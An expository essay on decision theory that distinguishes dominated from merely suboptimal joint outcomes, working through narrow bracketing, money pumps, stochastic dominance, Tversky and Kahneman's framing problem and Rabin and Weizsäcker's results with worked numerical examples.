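# Dominated and merely suboptimal joint outcomes, and what coherence arguments require

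## Separate choices and the two ways their joint result can fall short

An agent (a person, a firm or, on many accounts, a computer program) can make a series of choices that each seem sensible at the time but together turn out badly. The joint result can fall short in two ways. It is *dominated* if another available result was at least as good in every relevant comparison and better in at least one. It is *merely suboptimal* if no available result dominates it but one would have served the agent's own aims better. Philosophers have based well-known arguments about rationality, such as the money pump, on dominated results. A merely suboptimal result supports a weaker criticism that depends on what the agent wants.

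### Deciding one thing at a time

A woman walks into a street market with an umbrella in her bag. One stall sells umbrellas of exactly the same make for $6. Another stall buys them for $5. She can see both price boards from the entrance. So she has two choices to make, whether to buy and whether to sell, and a *combination* consists of one option from each. What the combination leaves her with, once she adds everything up, is its *joint result*. With two options in each choice there are four combinations:

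| Combination | Umbrellas at the end | Change in money |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and sell | 1 | −$1 |
| Buy, don't sell | 2 | −$6 |
| Sell, don't buy | 0 | +$5 |
| Do neither | 1 | $0 |

*Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) distinguishes people who bracket their choices *broadly*, assessing the consequences of all of them together, from people who bracket *narrowly*, making each choice in isolation. A broad bracketer in the market compares the rows of the table and picks the one she likes best. A narrow bracketer considers each stall separately. At the first, she decides that a spare umbrella is worth $6 and buys one. At the second, she decides that $5 is a decent price for an umbrella and sells one.

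The two women can differ in this way even if they want the same things. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) define a narrow bracketer as someone who evaluates decisions separately. In their formal version, she has one ranking of everything she might get and applies it separately to each set of options. A broad bracketer applies the same ranking once, to the set of all possible combinations.

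Nobody brackets broadly all the time, and it would be odd to demand it, since ten yes-or-no choices already make 1,024 combinations and thirty make more than a billion. A person might instead give some weight to the total and some to each part by itself, which *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2024) calls "partial-narrow" bracketing. Ellis and Freeman observe that researchers often assume people who fail to bracket broadly are bracketing narrowly, although the existing experiments did not test this assumption. Evidence that someone ignored some of the combinations is therefore not enough to show that she considered each choice entirely by itself.

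### A loss on anyone's terms, and a loss on some people's

The narrow bracketer leaves the market with one umbrella, just as she would have if she had made neither trade, but with a dollar less. If she prefers more money to less, she did worse than she could have, however she feels about umbrellas. Her best row in the table does depend on those feelings. She should have bought an umbrella and sold none if she would pay $20 for a spare, or sold hers and bought none if she would be glad to be rid of it. In either case, she had no reason to pick the top row.

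The verdict holds only if the table includes everything she cares about. If she enjoys haggling and an afternoon of it is worth more than a dollar to her, "do neither" no longer beats "buy and sell". The verdict also depends on her having seen both price boards. If she had found the second stall only after buying, she might have lost the dollar because of poor information rather than a fault in how she chose.

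Now suppose a saver has ten $1,000 bonds that all mature in the same week. As each bond pays out, she considers putting the money into a fund that has an even chance of gaining 50 percent or losing 30 percent over the coming year. Each time, she pictures $1,000 shrinking to $700 and keeps the money in cash. By Friday, all her savings, $10,000, are in cash. If she had put it all into the fund, she would have finished the year with either $15,000 or $7,000.

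Her result is not dominated, because no other combination open to her is better however chance turns out. Every dollar in the fund shrinks in the bad case, so any mixture would then leave her below $10,000. Whether she made a mistake therefore depends on her aims. Suppose she owes exactly $10,000 in tuition at the end of the year and falling short would be a disaster. Cash is certain to cover the bill, while any combination that includes the fund has an even chance of failing to cover it, so keeping everything in cash was right. Suppose instead that she has no bill to pay and would like to be richer, within reason. Then cash may well have been a mistake, and saying how large a mistake takes a few more concepts.

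A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. Let this second saver's utility be the square root of her total in dollars, so that each extra dollar adds a little less utility than the one before. Then $10,000 has a utility of 100, $15,000 has 122.47 and $7,000 has 83.67. The *expected utility* of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The fund's expected utility is half of 122.47 plus half of 83.67, or 103.07, which is more than the 100 she gets from cash. An *expected-utility maximizer* is an agent whose choices make this average as high as possible for one fixed utility function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the view that people ought to choose this way is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality,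 which concerns choosing means to one's ends.

Utility figures have meaning only in such comparisons, since doubling all of them would leave the saver's choices unchanged. Expressing her loss in dollars requires the fund's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that she values exactly as much as the fund. The square root of 10,623 is about 103.07, which is the fund's expected utility, so her certainty equivalent is $10,623. The fund's expected value, the average of its two outcomes, is $11,000. The difference of $377 is her *risk premium*, the most she would give up in expected value to avoid the risk. By keeping everything in cash, she ended up with $10,000 instead of a fund worth $10,623 to her, so the ten small decisions cost her the equivalent of $623.

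The same $10,000 in cash was the best available result for the first saver and a merely suboptimal one for the second. It would have been dominated if the bank had also offered an insured account that paid 3 percent and gave the same access to the money. Either saver could then have had $10,300 whatever happened to the fund, and both would have had reason to regret the cash. Whether a result is dominated depends on what else the agent could have had, so a single overlooked alternative can change the answer.

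### Money pumps and coherence arguments

A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it had at the start minus a payment. The two umbrella trades were already a small money pump. The textbook kind exploits circular preferences. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay on why expected utility has the status it does, gives an example with pizza. A diner prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza, and she pays the waiter one cent to change it to pineapple. Before the slice arrives, he offers to change it to onion for free, and she accepts. He then offers to change it back to mushroom, also for free, and she accepts again. She ends up with the slice she was going to get at the start and one cent less.

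Declining all three offers would have left her with the same slice and the cent. Her combination of choices is therefore dominated, as "buy and sell" was. No utility function could have produced it, because none can give onion a higher number than pineapple, pineapple higher than mushroom, and mushroom higher than onion. The three toppings can be strictly ordered in six ways, and a diner with any of these orderings would have kept her cent. The loss shows that her preferences have to change somehow, but not which topping she ought to like best.

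The fee need not be small. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, opens with the same kind of cycle, in which a dean with three job contracts charges a new professor $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges the professor holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the exchanges. Gustafsson calls this way of choosing myopic because the agent assesses each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make. This is narrow bracketing applied to successive choices. The simple pump's reliance on myopia is a weakness, since a diner who knew all three of the waiter's offers in advance, and could predict her own answers, would have taken the pineapple and refused the rest. Gustafsson then constructs other series of offers that exploit agents who do look ahead.

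A *coherence argument* starts from losses like these and ends with a rule about preferences. The central claim, roughly as stated in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), is that an entity whose preferences break the axioms of expected utility theory is liable to lose things it values. (The axioms are the consistency rules that an expected-utility maximizer's preferences obey; they rule out cycles like the diner's.) Philosophers usually conclude that a rational agent ought to obey the axioms. Writers on AI safety usually predict that sufficiently advanced AI systems will obey them and will therefore act like expected-utility maximizers. Both conclusions need further premises, and critics also dispute the central claim, most bluntly in *there are no coherence theorems*, which denies that any theorem establishes it.

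### What a critic needs to know

A critic needs to know less about an agent's preferences to fault a dominated result than to fault a merely suboptimal one. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives another example. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. As long as apples are worth anything to her, a critic can fault this without knowing how much she likes oranges, because she would have had three more apples and the same number of oranges if she had refused every trade.

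If Alice had finished with 5 apples and 2 oranges instead, she would have given up 3 apples and gained an orange compared with refusing every trade. Whether that is a good bargain depends on whether she values the extra orange more than the 3 apples. Anyone who called the result a mistake without knowing her preferences would be guessing at them or substituting their own.

This is why Rabin and Weizsäcker concentrate on dominated choices, which are mistakes for anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever their attitude to risk. They add that people who bracket narrowly will typically lose utility even when their choices are not dominated, and that we cannot infer how much utility participants in an experiment lost from the number of dominated choices they made. Showing that a choice is dominated makes the criticism of it secure, but the loss may still be small. Anyone would count the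 diner's missing cent as a loss, whereas the saver's much larger $623 no longer counts as one once we learn that she has a tuition bill to pay.

A sensible first step in judging a set of separate choices is to list the available combinations and check whether one dominates the combination the agent chose, because this check requires the least knowledge of the agent. If one does, the next step is to find the cause, since narrow bracketing, circular preferences and poor information can all produce the same loss. If none does, judging the choices requires learning the agent's utility function, or the objective someone assigned to it, and measuring the shortfall against that. The next step is to decide which criticism the choices support and whether it applies to the agent's preferences or only to its way of choosing. The experiments on people and AI systems come last, because it is hard to say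 what their results are evidence for without knowing which criticism they could support.

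## Testing whether a combination of choices is dominated

Checking a set of choices for dominance means listing every combination the agent could have chosen, deciding what counts as the result, working out the joint result of each combination, and comparing them. This was easy in the market with the two umbrella stalls, because nothing depended on chance and there were only umbrellas and money to keep track of. Most cases need more care, and it is easy to go wrong in the first two steps.

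### Listing the combinations and fixing the result

We remove from the full list any combination the agent could not have had, such as two overlapping shifts or two purchases that together exceed her budget. If she makes the choices one after another, each entry in the list is a plan that specifies a choice at each point she might reach. A plan may depend on what she will have learned by the time she acts ("if the waiter comes back with onion, refuse it") but not on what she will learn only afterwards ("take the gamble if it is going to win").

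Defining the result of a combination of choices means deciding what to include and whether to add the parts together. It is natural to add the winnings from two bets paid out on the same evening, but many results don't add up so naturally. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, describe a policy that gives one person an income of 1 and another person nothing, with each equally likely to receive the income. The total is always 1, as it would be if each person received a half. A policymaker who looks only at the total treats the two policies as equivalent, but one who dislikes inequality does not. Zhang (2021), in *A Theory of Choice Bracketing Under Risk*, keeps the parts separate by defining an outcome as a pair, with one entry from each source. The entries can stand for two gambles, two periods of consumption or two different goods.

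Whether one combination dominates another can depend on whether amounts received at different dates are added together or compared separately. If only the total matters, nothing today and eleven dollars next year dominates ten dollars today and nothing next year, but neither dominates the other if the two dates count separately.

### Statewise, stochastic and by dimension

A *state* is a complete account of how everything uncertain turns out. One combination *statewise dominates* another if it is no worse in any state and better in at least one possible state. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman call choosing the dominant option perhaps the most obvious principle of rational choice. Applying it doesn't require knowing any probabilities or the agent's attitude to risk. It does assume that she wants more of whatever the result measures and that her choice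 doesn't affect which state occurs. Without the second assumption, a student could argue that studying is dominated because she will either pass or fail, and in both cases she would rather have spent the week at the beach.

*Stochastic dominance* compares chances instead of states. Let F(x) be the probability that a combination leaves the agent with x or less; this is its *distribution function*. A combination with distribution function F stochastically dominates one with distribution function G if

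F(x) ≤ G(x) for every amount x, and F(x) < G(x) for at least one x.

The smaller function is the better one, since a lower chance of ending up with x or less is a higher chance of ending up with more than x. (Strictly, this is *first-order* stochastic dominance. Second-order dominance and its relatives hold between more pairs of gambles, but they build in an assumption about attitudes to risk.)

Suppose one ticket pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $11 if the same coin lands tails. The tails ticket stochastically dominates the heads ticket because it offers the same chance of a larger prize. It does not dominate statewise, because if the coin lands heads, it pays nothing and the heads ticket pays $10. Statewise dominance does, however, imply stochastic dominance. If one combination pays at least as much as another in every state, then whenever the second pays more than some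 amount x, so does the first, so the first is at least as likely to pay more than x. Tversky and Kahneman describe stochastic dominance as a slightly stronger condition than statewise dominance, and it is stronger as a demand on the chooser because it rules out more choices. It also assumes that only the chances of getting each amount matter, so that a prize on tails is worth as much as the same prize on heads.

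*Dominance by dimension* applies when the agent cares about several goods that we cannot simply add up. One combination dominates another in this way if it provides at least as much of every good and more of at least one. Alice's apples and oranges were an example. The comparison assumes that she would always like more of each good and that the list of goods is complete. If chance is also involved, we can compare the combinations good by good within each state.

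### Tversky and Kahneman's problem

The best-known dominated combination comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked people to make two choices presented together. With the original amounts divided by a hundred, as in several later papers, the choices are:

| First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|
| A: gain $2.40 for certain | C: lose $7.50 for certain |
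| B: 25% chance to gain $10, 75% chance to gain nothing | D: 75% chance to lose $10, 25% chance to lose nothing |

Both choices count towards the chooser's total gain or loss, and the four combinations give these totals:

| Combination | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A with C | −$5.10 for certain | −$5.10 |
| A with D | 25%: +$2.40; 75%: −$7.60 | −$5.10 |
| B with C | 25%: +$2.50; 75%: −$7.50 | −$5.00 |
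| B with D | 1/16: +$10; 6/16: $0; 9/16: −$10 | −$5.00 |

Each of the two middle rows combines one gamble with a fixed amount, so we only have to add $2.40 to each of D's payoffs and subtract $7.50 from each of B's. The last row combines both gambles, so its probabilities depend on how their draws are related. The figures assume that the draws are independent, which makes the chance of winning on B and avoiding the loss on D 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16.

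A with D, which was also the most popular answer, has the same probabilities as B with C but leaves the chooser ten cents worse off in each case. The distribution functions give the chance of getting a particular amount or less. From −$7.60 up to just below −$7.50, that chance is 75 percent for A with D and zero for B with C. From $2.40 up to just below $2.50, it is 100 percent for A with D and 75 percent for B with C. The two functions are equal everywhere else, so B with C stochastically dominates A with D, whatever the chooser's attitude to risk.

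None of the other combinations is dominated. Only A with C rules out a loss larger than $5.10. B with C offers a chance of a gain, which A with C does not, and it cannot lose the full $10, as B with D can. Only B with D offers a chance of winning $10. Someone who dislikes risk will prefer A with C to A with D, because they have the same average outcome and A with C is certain, but that preference reflects her tastes. A risk-lover could reasonably prefer A with D to A with C, but would still have no reason to choose A with D over B with C.

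### Dominated without a sure loss

People often retell this example as though the chooser throws away ten cents whatever happens. Whether she does depends on how the two gambles are drawn. The problem as Crowley and Bloom, in *AD/BC Problem*, reproduce it gives the chances of each gamble and no word on how the draws are related, but Tversky and Kahneman state in their later article that they assumed independent play, and Rabin and Weizsäcker told the participants in their own version that all draws were independent. There are then four states:

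| State | Probability | A with C | A with D | B with C | B with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B wins, D costs nothing | 1/16 | −5.10 | 2.40 | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| B wins, D loses | 3/16 | −5.10 | −7.60 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| B wins nothing, D costs nothing | 3/16 | −5.10 | 2.40 | −7.50 | 0.00 |
| B wins nothing, D loses | 9/16 | −5.10 | −7.60 | −7.50 | −10.00 |

In the third row, which has a probability of 3 in 16, A with D pays $9.90 more than B with C, so B with C does not statewise dominate A with D. Rabin and Weizsäcker write that the better combination equals the worse one plus a sure ten cents, and Ke and Zhang write that it always yields ten cents more. Both statements are true of the two distributions, but not state by state.

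The difference matters to anyone who hopes to exploit the mistake. Suppose a trader who holds A with D persuades someone who holds B with C to swap. The trader gains ten cents in the first and last rows and $10.10 in the second, but loses $9.90 in the third. He makes ten cents on average but could easily lose money on a single swap, a risk the waiter who sold pizza swaps to the diner did not run.

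A small change to the rules would turn the example into a sure loss. Suppose a single draw from the numbers 1 to 4 settled both gambles. On a 1, the gamble in B would win and the gamble in D would lose nothing. On any other number, B would win nothing and D would lose. Each gamble would keep its original chances. A with D would then pay $2.40 on a 1 and −$7.60 otherwise, while B with C would pay $2.50 on a 1 and −$7.50 otherwise. B with C would be ahead by ten cents in every state, so the trader's profit would be certain. This works only if B wins on the same number on which D loses nothing. If B won on a 1 and D lost nothing on a 2, A with D would come out ahead whenever the number was 2.

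When the draws are independent, the criticism of A with D needs a premise beyond statewise dominance: only the distribution of total money matters, so two gambles with the same chances of each total are equally good. Call the tied version of the better combination BC*. It statewise dominates A with D, so it is better. It also has exactly the same chances of each total as the independently drawn B with C. By the extra premise, B with C is therefore as good as BC*, and so better than A with D. Ke and Zhang include this premise in their definition of a preference that satisfies dominance, which must treat any two lotteries with the same distribution of total income as equally good.

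The premise fails if "total money" leaves out money that is correlated with the gamble's outcome. Suppose a house worth $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of burning down. An insurance policy pays $100,000 if it does, and a lottery ticket pays $101,000 with an independent 1 percent chance. Judged by payouts alone, the ticket stochastically dominates the policy, but a homeowner has an excellent reason to prefer the policy, which pays when she has lost her house. The dominance disappears once we count the house, because only the ticket leaves her with some chance of having nothing. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, this defence would require the chooser's other income to be connected with B's draw or D's. If it is independent of both, adding it to every total still leaves the combination of B and C ten cents ahead in distribution.

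A dislike of regret doesn't justify choosing A with D either. Regret depends on which outcomes occur together, so a person who wants to avoid it cares about states as well as chances. But if she chooses A with D, the most she can miss out on is $10.10, with a probability of 3 in 16. If she chooses B with C, it is $9.90, with the same probability. In the remaining 10 cases out of 16, only A with D leaves her with anything to regret. To prefer A with D, she would have to care about the draws themselves, and want D's to go well more than B's for some reason unconnected with the money.

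Decision theorists seem to accept this. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) calls the requirement never to choose a stochastically dominated option almost entirely uncontroversial, and identifies no widely discussed normative theory that violates it. The paper also formulates a much more permissive theory, on which an option is rationally permissible if and only if no available option stochastically dominates it. That theory would permit anyone, cautious or reckless, to choose three of the four combinations. So the criticism of A with D is about as secure as any criticism of a risky choice, though it rests on one more premise than the criticism of the umbrella trades.

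### A case with two goods

To illustrate dominance by dimension, suppose a taxi driver decides each morning how long to work that day. On Thursday fares bring in $20 an hour and she works 12 hours. On Friday they bring in $30 an hour and she works 6. She earns $240 on Thursday and $180 on Friday, a total of $420 for 18 hours. Had she worked 6 hours on Thursday and 12 on Friday, she would have earned $120 and $360, a total of $480 for the same 18 hours.

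If she cares about money and free time, the swap gives her $60 more and exactly as much free time. Other combinations dominate her choice too:

| Thursday hours | Friday hours | Total hours | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 18 | $420 |
| 6 | 12 | 18 | $480 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | $440 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | $420 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | $300 |

The third row gives her more money and two more hours off, and the fourth gives her the same money and three more hours off. The last row gives her $120 less than her actual choices did but eight more hours off, so the dominance test cannot rank it against them. The test also doesn't settle which of the three rows that dominate hers is best, since someone who badly needs money will take the second and someone who is tired may well take the fourth.

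Several ordinary facts could change the verdict. Twelve hours in Friday traffic may exhaust her far more than twelve quiet hours on Thursday. In that case, rest is a third good, and the swap gives her less of it. She may also have had a dentist's appointment on Friday afternoon. If she could not move it, twelve hours on Friday were never available, and the second, third and fourth rows should be removed from the list. If she could have moved it but preferred not to, free time on Friday and free time on Thursday are separate goods, and the swap gives up six hours of one to gain six of the other.

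She may also not have known on Thursday what Friday's rate would be. Suppose it was equally likely to be $30 or $10 an hour. At $10, her actual hours would have earned $300 and the swapped hours only $240. The swap then does better in one state and worse in the other, so it does not statewise dominate. Both schedules earn $360 on average, and the swap only adds risk. The swap looked obviously better on Saturday, when both rates were known, but that conclusion would have been plainly wrong on Thursday morning.

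### The size of a violation

Rabin and Weizsäcker measure how badly a choice violates stochastic dominance by asking how much we could deduct from the better gamble, whatever happens, before it stopped being at least as good as the worse one. A gamble with distribution function F dominates one with distribution function G by an amount δ if

F(x + δ) ≤ G(x) for every amount x.

Anyone who prefers more money to less will then find the first gamble at least as desirable as the second plus a sure payment of δ. For Tversky and Kahneman's problem the largest such δ is ten cents, because B with C has the same distribution as A with D, shifted up by ten cents. If we deducted eleven cents from B with C, it could lose $7.61, which is more than A with D can lose. The original amounts are a hundred times larger, so the violation there is $10.

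This measure gives the least that the mistake is worth to anyone, and the average loss can be much bigger, as in another of Rabin and Weizsäcker's problems. The first choice is between a sure $850 and an even chance of winning $100 or $1,600. The second is between a sure loss of $650 and an even chance of losing $1,550 or winning $100. Taking the sure gain and the risky loss leads to −$700 or +$950 with equal chances. The reverse choices lead to −$550 or +$950 with equal chances, so they dominate. Rabin and Weizsäcker report that they are better by $75 on average.

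By the δ measure, though, this violation has size zero. The best outcome is $950 either way, so if we charged one dollar for the better combination, its best outcome would fall to $949, below what the dominated combination can reach. Someone who cared enormously about reaching exactly $950 and hardly at all about the size of her losses would not pay the dollar. The tails ticket is likewise worth fifty cents more on average than the heads ticket but dominates it by zero, because either ticket may pay nothing. A reported size therefore means little unless we know which measure was used. The δ holds for everyone who wants more money, and the average measures the loss to someone indifferent to risk.

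### Comparisons that go wrong

The most tempting mistake is to judge a combination by how the gambles turned out. In the table of four states, each combination is the best of the four in exactly one row. B with D is best if both gambles turn out well, A with C if both turn out badly, and the dominated A with D if B would have won nothing and D costs nothing. Any of the four can therefore look like a good or bad choice afterward, depending on which state occurred. A with C would look best most often, in 9 cases out of 16. But A with D is dominated even when it pays $2.40, and B with C is not dominated even when it loses $7.50. The test has to compare the combinations across all the states that were possible at the time of the choice, or compare all their possible payoffs and the chances of each.

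Another error is to leave out a good, which may be less tangible than rest or an afternoon's haggling. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a loss may feel different when someone regards it as the cost of obtaining a benefit rather than as a loss with nothing to show for it, so people may experience two outcomes with the same total differently. Rabin and Weizsäcker consider a related defence of people who treat risks separately. Gains and losses are also news, which can please or upset us before it changes what we spend, and if the news arrives at different times, it can be rational to treat each risk by itself. They reject this defence for their own experiment because the participants learned the results of both gambles at once. The defence would need to be taken seriously if one gamble were settled today and the other next spring.

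The opposite mistake is to keep adding goods until no choice is ever dominated. The test loses its point if the driver's actual hours can be defended by citing a taste that nobody, including her, had noticed before. A fair rule is to accept an extra good only if it also explains other things she does, or if she would have named it before learning the result of the comparison.

The remaining error is to compare the choice with something that was not available. This is easy to do with Tversky and Kahneman's problem, which requires a choice between C and D. Someone who takes A with D could not have taken the $2.40 and skipped the second choice. She has a three in four chance of losing money, but every combination loses at least $5 on average, so ending up poorer than she began is no sign of a mistake. The umbrella buyer could walk past both stalls, but someone facing this problem cannot decline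 both choices. Of the combinations she can choose, only B with C dominates A with D.

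## Why separate choices produce dominated combinations

The taxi driver worked her last six hours on Thursday for $20 each and turned down another six on Friday at $30. The woman in the market paid $6 for an umbrella and let one go for $5. Each made two separate choices that traded off the same two goods at different *rates of exchange*. A rate of exchange is how much of one good an agent gives up for a unit of another. When the rates differ and she can move some of the trade from one choice to the other, she can end up with the same amount of one good and more of the other. A narrow bracketer doesn't notice that the rates differ because she never compares the two choices.

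### Rice and beans

A cook buys rice and beans for one kitchen at two shops. At the east shop a bag of rice costs $1 and a bag of beans $2. At the west shop the prices are the other way round. The first row of the table shows what she buys, and the other two show cheaper ways of buying the same food:

| | East shop | West shop | Total food | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her purchases | 2 rice, 4 beans ($10) | 4 rice, 2 beans ($10) | 6 rice, 6 beans | $20 |
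| Baskets swapped | 4 rice, 2 beans ($8) | 2 rice, 4 beans ($8) | 6 rice, 6 beans | $16 |
| Each good where it is cheap | 6 rice ($6) | 6 beans ($6) | 6 rice, 6 beans | $12 |

At the east shop she paid $2 more than the rice-heavy basket cost, for two more bags of beans and two fewer of rice. At the west shop she paid $2 more for two more bags of rice and two fewer of beans. If she had chosen the other basket at each shop, she would have had the same food for $4 less.

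Economists would also call her purchases inconsistent. When a shopper buys one basket but could have afforded another, they infer that she prefers the one she bought. The cook's purchase at the east shop reveals that she prefers the bean-heavy basket, because she could have bought the rice-heavy one for $8. By the same reasoning, her purchase at the west shop reveals the opposite preference. No single utility function that increases with both food and money could lead to both purchases.

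In 2011 the economists Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed a *money pump index* to measure how serious such an inconsistency is. For two purchases, we take how much more each basket cost than the other would have cost at the same prices, add the two differences, and divide by total spending. The cook's index is ($2 + $2)/$20, or 20 percent. A trader who knew her habits could earn the $4 by buying each basket at the shop where it costs $8 and selling it to her for $10, its price at the other shop.

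She loses the $4 only if she makes both purchases and cares only about their total. If she had planned both purchases but tossed a coin to decide which shop to visit, her plans would have been just as inconsistent, but she would have come home with one $10 basket and no second basket to swap. The same is true of an experiment that asks people to make many choices and pays out one of them at random.

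A buyer can also waste money this way without any inconsistency. Suppose another cook always spends half her money on rice and half on beans. With $10 at each shop, she buys 5 bags of rice and 2.5 of beans in the east, and 2.5 of rice and 5 of beans in the west. At either shop the other basket would have cost $12.50, more than she spent, so her purchases are consistent and her money pump index is zero. Yet she has paid $20 for 7.5 bags of each, which she could have bought for $15 by buying all her rice in the east and all her beans in the west. Because she applied the same sensible tastes separately to each shop's prices, she gave up two bags of rice for each additional bag of beans in the east, but only half a bag in the west.

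Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, work out when bracketing can never matter. Let M(X) be the money value that a person puts on a bundle X. They prove that she makes the same choices separately and jointly, whatever the options, only if

M(X + Y) = M(X) + M(Y) for all bundles X and Y.

With several goods and no risk, this means her utility is linear, so her rate of exchange between any two goods never changes. Their example is a person who is always willing to do one extra task for one extra dollar, and never for less. If the thirtieth task tires her more than the first, she can turn down well-paid tasks in one choice and accept worse-paid ones in another. The condition is less strict if the choices have only money in common. If one choice settles all her work and another all her food, the condition allows her to tire of work and get full, as long as her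 utility is separable and linear in money.

### Paying to avoid a risk

An agent making a risky choice trades expected money for lower risk. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, gamble B is D with $10 added to each payoff, so the two carry the same risk. Someone who takes the sure $2.40 instead of B gives up ten cents of expected value to avoid that risk. If she then takes D instead of the sure loss of $7.50, she turns down a chance to avoid the same risk for free, since D also loses $7.50 on average. The reverse choices would have left her with the same risk and ten more cents.

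Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that a much smaller difference in risk attitudes is enough to produce dominated combinations. Let L be a gamble, and let L + s be the same gamble with a fixed amount s, positive or negative, added to every payoff. The risk premium π(L) is the average payoff of L minus its certainty equivalent, CE(L). If a narrow bracketer's risk premiums for L and L + s differ by more than δ, then there is a pair of independent choices, with two options each, in which she picks a combination that is stochastically dominated by an amount δ (Proposition 1).

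To prove it, suppose that L + s has the larger premium, and let ε be a very small sum. Offer her two choices:

- L + s, or CE(L + s) + ε for certain;
- L, or CE(L) − ε for certain.

She takes the sure amount in place of L + s, because it is slightly more than the gamble is worth to her. She keeps L, because the sure amount offered for it is slightly too low. Her total is L + CE(L + s) + ε. The reverse choices would have given her a total distributed like L + s + CE(L) − ε. Both totals contain the gamble L, so they differ only by a fixed sum:

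s + CE(L) − CE(L + s) − 2ε = π(L + s) − π(L) − 2ε.

The difference between the premiums is more than δ, so with a small enough ε the reverse choices are better by at least δ. The proof assumes only that she has a complete ranking of gambles, prefers more money, and has a certainty equivalent for each gamble. She doesn't have to maximize expected utility.

For example, an agent might have utility equal to the square root of the amount in dollars and apply it to each choice separately. The low gamble is an even chance of $0 or $100, and the high gamble is an even chance of $300 or $400.

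| Gamble | Average payoff | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium | Sure amount offered | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: $0 or $100 | $50 | $25.00 | $25.00 | $26 | Sure amount |
| High: $300 or $400 | $350 | $348.21 | $1.79 | $348 | Gamble |

She ends with $326 or $426, each with a probability of one half. The reverse choices would have given her $348 or $448 with the same probabilities, which is $22 more. (The gap between the premiums is $23.21, but the two offers had to be $1.21 better than break-even, in total, for her to choose as she did.)

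She uses one utility function for both choices. She has no circular preferences, never seeks risk, and treats gains and losses alike. She maximizes expected utility each time, and either choice would be right if it were the only one she had to make. Her mistake is to treat $26 and $348 as if each were all the money she would have, when the $348 could have made the risk of the low gamble worth taking. Rabin and Weizsäcker conclude that obeying the axioms of expected utility in each separate choice is not enough to make someone rational in the sense people usually associate with the theory.

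If she counts her savings in each choice, the danger almost disappears. Suppose she has $10,000 in savings and adds it to every payoff before taking the square root. Her risk premiums are then 6.2 cents for the low gamble and 6.0 cents for the high one, and no offers of this kind could cost her as much as a fifth of a cent. This is true even if she still ignores one choice when making the other, because with the savings included, her utility function is nearly straight over the amounts at stake.

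### Who is safe

The construction fails if the agent's risk premium for a gamble stays the same whatever fixed sum we add to its payoffs. Among expected-utility maximizers, only those with *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA, have this property. Their utility functions have the form

v(x) = α − β exp(−rx),

where α only shifts the scale, r measures aversion to risk, and β has the same sign as r so that more money is better. When r is close to zero, the function is close to a straight line and the agent is nearly risk-neutral. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is

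CE(X) = −(1/r) ln E[exp(−rX)],

where E stands for the average over the possible payoffs. Adding a sum s to X multiplies the exponential by exp(−rs), which comes out of the average and raises the certainty equivalent by exactly s. So she gives up the same expected value to avoid a given risk wherever it appears.

Rabin and Weizsäcker also state the converse, that a narrow bracketer with CARA preferences never makes a dominated combination of independent choices. If X and Y are independent, the average of exp(−r(X + Y)) is the product of the averages of exp(−rX) and exp(−rY), so CE(X + Y) = CE(X) + CE(Y). Maximizing the value of each part therefore maximizes the value of the total, and she loses nothing by deciding separately, even by her own standards. The result offers little reassurance, since Rabin and Weizsäcker report wide agreement among economists that CARA is not the class of preferences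 that best fits human choices.

For other expected-utility maximizers, Rabin and Weizsäcker's Proposition 2 gives a lower bound on the largest possible loss. The bound, K, is the largest horizontal gap, measured in money, between the agent's utility function over some range of amounts and the CARA curve that stays closest to it. For any amount below K, there is a pair of independent choices, using only payoffs within that range, in which she picks a combination dominated by more than that amount. For the average preferences they estimated from a survey, K was about $183 over a range from −$1,550 to $2,500.

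For most utility functions that economists use, K grows without limit as the range widens. With square-root utility, if we multiply every amount in the example by a hundred, the agent makes the same choices but gives up $2,200 instead of $22. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that people are arguably less likely to bracket narrowly when so much is at stake.

The propositions show that harmful pairs of choices exist, but not how often people face them. Still, one such pair among a person's many choices is enough to make her whole combination dominated, because reversing that pair would improve her total whatever she did in the others.

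### Looking at the total part of the time

An agent who gives some weight to her total might seem to be out of danger. Rabin and Weizsäcker's Proposition 3 covers such an agent. She maximizes

κ × E[u(total)] + (1 − κ) × (the sum of E[u(part)] over her separate choices),

where κ is the weight on the total and is less than 1. If u is smooth, increasing and not CARA, there is still a pair of independent choices, each between a sure amount and a fifty-fifty gamble, in which she picks a dominated combination. This is true even if κ is very close to 1.

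The square-root agent shows how this works. With offers of $26 and $348, a weight of 15 percent on the total is enough to save her: she takes both gambles, and no other combination dominates that one. But a higher offer for the low gamble brings the problem back:

| Weight on the total | Sure amount offered instead of the low gamble | Her result | Result of the reverse choices |
|---|---|---|---|
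| 0% | $26 | $326 or $426 | $348 or $448 |
| 50% | $30 | $330 or $430 | $348 or $448 |
| 90% | $42 | $342 or $442 | $348 or $448 |

In every row she turns down $348 and takes the high gamble. As she attends more to the total, she demands more for giving up the low gamble, so she loses less. At 90 percent, she loses $6 in this example.

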